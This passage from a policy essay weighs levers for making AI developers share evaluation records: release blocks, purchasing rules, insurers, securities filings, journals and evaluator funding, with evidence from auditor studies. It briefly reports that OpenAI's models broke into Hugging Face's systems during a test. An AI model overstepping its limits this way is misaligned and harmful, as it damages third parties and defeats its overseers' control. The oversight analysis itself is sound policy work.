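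Blocking a release costs a company much more. If a developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, a 30-day delay would postpone or eliminate about $1.6 billion of that revenue. The cost also rises with the model's value, so legislators don't have to guess the right fine in advance.

If a developer may not sell a model until a regulator has received the transcripts and test settings, the regulator also doesn't need to investigate whether they are missing. Journals can use the same approach by requiring authors to deposit their data before publication. Someone still has to check that the files are complete.

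Blocking a release also hurts customers, though, and a delay could keep a safer model off the market while people go on using an older one. Blocking releases does nothing about incidents after release or about models that only staff use. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop internal use, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying them, but only if a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", so a missing report would not be enough. A sensible rule would block a release only if documents on a short list were missing, and would give the regulator a few days to confirm that it had them.

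### What critics of legal duties say

Some critics expect lawyers to take over safety reports once a mistake in one can lead to a fine. A company may then replace its engineers' honest doubts with careful, empty sentences. This already happens without fines, as Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" showed. SB 53 reduces the danger a little by exempting false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. Requiring transcripts and settings along with the report would be a better protection, since lawyers who soften its conclusions still can't rewrite the record of a test without committing fraud.

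Others worry about the burden on small companies. A $3 million compliance bill would take 0.6% of revenue from a company earning $500 million a year and 0.003% from one earning $100 billion. The state laws address this by putting most duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would add duties in steps. Flat fines have the opposite problem, because they are too light on large companies. A $1 million fine takes 200 times as large a share of revenue from the smaller company as from the larger one, which is a good reason to set fines as a percentage of revenue.

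The objection that mandates discourage candour is stronger. Engineers who know that a regulator may read their messages could stop writing down their worries, and a company could search less carefully for incidents it would have to report. Confidential reporting helps with the first problem, and waiving the fine for prompt reports of accidental lapses would help with the second. The law could also require companies to search for incidents and punish those that don't. But these measures mostly help keep the regulator informed. If every report stays confidential, outside researchers will know little more than they did before the law passed.

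Cruz's complaint about different state laws is also partly justified. A developer that discovers an incident in 2027 may have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California, using different forms. New York has partly prepared for this, since its new office can accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. One national form would be simpler for everyone, but overriding the state laws before Congress requires one would remove three imperfect duties without replacing them.

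## Who controls money or resources that an AI developer needs?

A funder can withhold money until the evidence arrives, as NIH and the Wellcome Trust did with grants, whereas a regulator has to prove a breach before it can collect a fine. But leading AI developers do not depend on grants. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has raised $141 billion, of which it still has $131 billion.

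Organisations other than research funders could make sharing a condition of the money or resources they provide to developers. Government buyers have required some documentation, and securities law has led Anthropic to make long disclosures, but neither has given outsiders test transcripts or access to models. Research funders have little influence over developers, but much more over the evaluators who check them.

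### Government buyers

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing rules for US federal agencies, issued memo M-26-04. It tells agencies to get four things from anyone selling them a large language model: an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. The memo carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so safety is not its main purpose. A developer can probably meet the card requirement with a system card it has already published, which gives outsiders nothing new. But an agency could use the same requirement to ask for the transcripts and settings behind the card's cybersecurity tests.

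The federal money at stake is small. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. A month earlier, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, or about 1% of Anthropic's current quarterly revenue.

Exclusion is a more serious threat. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that an appeals court let the designation stand in September, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has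 warned investors about the Pentagon.

The government can therefore turn away one leading developer and buy from the others, but it could not easily turn them all away at once. In this case, it used its power to win fewer limits on a model's use, which did not help anyone judge the model's risks.

### Public computing programmes

Governments also give researchers time on public supercomputers, through schemes such as the National AI Research Resource pilot in the US. Academics and small companies need this time, so a programme could make them deposit their test records before they apply again. That wouldn't influence leading developers, who don't need the time. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, far more than any public research programme spends.

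Control of land with enough electricity might be a better source of leverage. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy picked four of its sites for private AI data centres. The department could require incident reporting in the leases. A developer that disliked the terms could build on private land, so this would work only while suitable sites were scarce.

### Business customers

SoftwareSeni's *How to Require Evaluation Artifacts from AI Vendors Before Signing Any Contract* advises companies to demand the test data, the prompts, the scoring code and results from at least three runs. The list is good, but it comes from a supplier's blog and isn't evidence that customers get any of these items.

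European banks have a firmer basis for asking, because since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required their contracts with technology suppliers to include inspection and audit rights when the service supports a critical function. A bank that ran such a service on Claude or GPT could use those rights to examine the developer's controls. But the law is meant to keep banks running, and the findings would go to the bank and its supervisors.

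Most customers have a narrower interest than the public does. A company buying a coding assistant wants it to work and to keep the company's data confidential, but it isn't paying to protect a stranger whose network the developer's next model breaks into during a test. A customer can threaten to switch to a rival, but the rival may disclose just as little, so several large customers would have to demand the same disclosures.

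A shared certificate would make that easier. Desai describes a new offering from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Customers could require the certificate in a single line of a contract, but researchers would still need the records behind it.

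### Insurers

An insurer has to pay for the losses it covers, so it has its own reason to want incident records. Some insurers are already reluctant to cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

Leading developers can manage with limited insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering using investors' money to settle claims. A $300 million policy would equal about 0.2% of the cash Anthropic now holds. Insurers have more power over the smaller companies that build products on the developers' models, unless a law makes developers buy cover.

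### Investors and securities regulators

Investors have the most leverage while a company is trying to sell them shares. Anthropic's computing commitments are about six times its cash, so it needs rapid growth, more investors or both. Investors' influence drops after they buy, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control for a long time through a special class of share.

Securities law requires companies to disclose some information to investors. An American company files a registration statement, called an S-1, before it first sells shares to the public. If the statement is false or misleading on an important point, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A developer that writes a misleading system card faces no liability as direct as this.

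The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Nolan reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But length is a poor measure of candour, because companies can be sued for leaving out a risk and lose almost nothing by adding another warning. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. A warning that models could cause a disaster doesn't show how a particular model did on a particular test.

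The passage on Anthropic's own safety threshold is more informative. The August risk report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations and overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Fear of a lawsuit is a plausible reason for that admission, since an investor who later learned that Anthropic had crossed its own line could claim that the company had hidden it. But METR had published its assessment only five days earlier, along with a review that criticised the August wording, so staying silent would have been awkward in any document. One case isn't enough to separate the two pressures, and they may well have reinforced each other, because METR made the issue public and securities law made it risky to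 ignore. The admission is still carefully worded, and leaves open whether the speed-up Anthropic had already seen was enough to meet the threshold.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues false claims about AI. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by exaggerating what its AI could do. The SEC would find it harder to catch a developer that understates a danger.

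Incident rules have a similar gap. A listed company must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors, but the rule covers attacks on the company's own systems. If Hugging Face had been listed in July, it might have had to report the break-in by OpenAI's models, while OpenAI might not have had to.

### Conferences and journals

In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to state on a checklist whether their code and data were available. They could answer "no" if they gave a reason. In the stricter datasets and benchmarks track, organisers could reject a paper without review if the authors had not supplied the data. Deposit rules of this kind worked for genetics journals.

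Peer review can also get developers to disclose more. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, added information about training data and safety to its paper on the R1 model after reviewers asked for it. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, but the model had been out since January, so people deciding whether to use it went eight months without those details.

Conferences routinely reject papers, so their threat to do so is credible. But it puts little pressure on a developer, which doesn't need a published paper to sell a model. The developer's researchers may care more, because publications help their careers, and a strict conference could at least get better records for the papers they want to publish.

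### Conditions on evaluators and academics

METR says its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Any of them could attach conditions to its next grant.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. They should give enough detail for readers to judge a test's limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance specifically for third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are nine countries and the EU. A funder could choose one of these documents, require its grantees to follow it and hold back the last instalment until they had published.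 There are few enough evaluators for a member of staff to read every report.

Funders should also refuse to support agreements that let a developer block publication or rewrite an evaluator's conclusions. They can still accept some redactions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redactions for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. A grant could forbid such agreements, permit redactions on those grounds, and require the evaluator to disclose any redactions.

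A strict grant condition would have forced METR to turn down its October review of Anthropic's misalignment risks unless Anthropic gave up its right to veto publication. An evaluator that refuses such terms alone can also lose the job to one that accepts them. If the main funders all adopted the same condition, fewer nonprofits would accept a veto, but developers could still hire a commercial firm that needs no grants.

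Shared tools are less contentious. The AI Security Institute already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so universities don't each have to build their own. Funders could also pay for a secure archive of transcripts and for staff to check that the files are complete. They could buy computing credits for evaluators too. METR accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies, and a grant for these tokens would let it test a released model without relying on the developer's generosity. Testing an unreleased model would still require the developer's permission.

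### Who should pay the evaluators?

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet.

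$200 million a year is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it would be an enormous budget for most nonprofits. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources, so the scale of this investment is a point in its favour.

However, Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a problem. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In a letter on the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, the AI Evaluator Forum said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition Accenture does not meet.

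Anthropic uses a different test, under which evaluators should not depend on the developer financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's money, but the staff whose work is built around Claude might still feel dependent on Anthropic. Financial auditors had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

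METR has gone further than most to avoid such ties. It refuses both payment from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Barnes, described an earlier, less strict policy in an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, writing that METR was open to some donations from these employees, but not from senior decision-makers. Barnes also listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives.

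Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, while staff move between all three. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to protect its future access.

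These ties do not show that any particular finding is biased, and METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important point. Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether an evaluator is being fair or is cautious about criticizing a developer. Funders could help by publishing their holdings in AI companies, which would take little effort.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

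The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to hire private environmental auditors, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on about half of 473 plants for two years:

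1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate emissions (dust and soot), but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken a limit. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on auditors to pass them.

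The experiment tested these changes together, so we can't tell how much central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Credit ratings isolate the effect of who pays more cleanly, though without random assignment. Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

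### Three ways to pay

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. The plan calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small. But the Forum is the developers' own association, and if it controlled the fund, developers could choose their examiners together instead of separately.

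The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system closer to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign the auditors itself. The weakness is that a company could leave after a bad report. To prevent that, the fee would have to be compulsory, as it is for the American board that oversees financial auditors.

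| | The developer pays an evaluator it chose | Developers pay into a pool | Taxpayers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak, because a harsh report could cost the evaluator its next contract | Good if an outside body assigns evaluators; poor if the industry does | Good with respect to developers, but politicians can apply pressure |
| Capacity | Potentially large, as Anthropic's plans show | A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone | Depends on yearly budgets and on matching industry salaries |
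| Speed | Can start within weeks | Probably months for a voluntary pool and longer for a compulsory one | Quick at existing institutes, slow for a new one |

Payment by developers is defensible as a stopgap, because new models will be released before Congress designs a fund. In the long run, a compulsory pool looks better, with public money for work that no company wants to support. Either arrangement should include repeat checks. A second team could rerun a few of the first team's tests, although it could not check a judgement such as "very low risk" in the same way.

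State law required Gujarat's plants to undergo an audit, so a harsh auditor did not have to worry about being shut out of the industry. Central payment alone would not give AI evaluators that protection. METR already works without developers' money and can still lose its access. A fund that assigned evaluators would need the power to make developers give them access.
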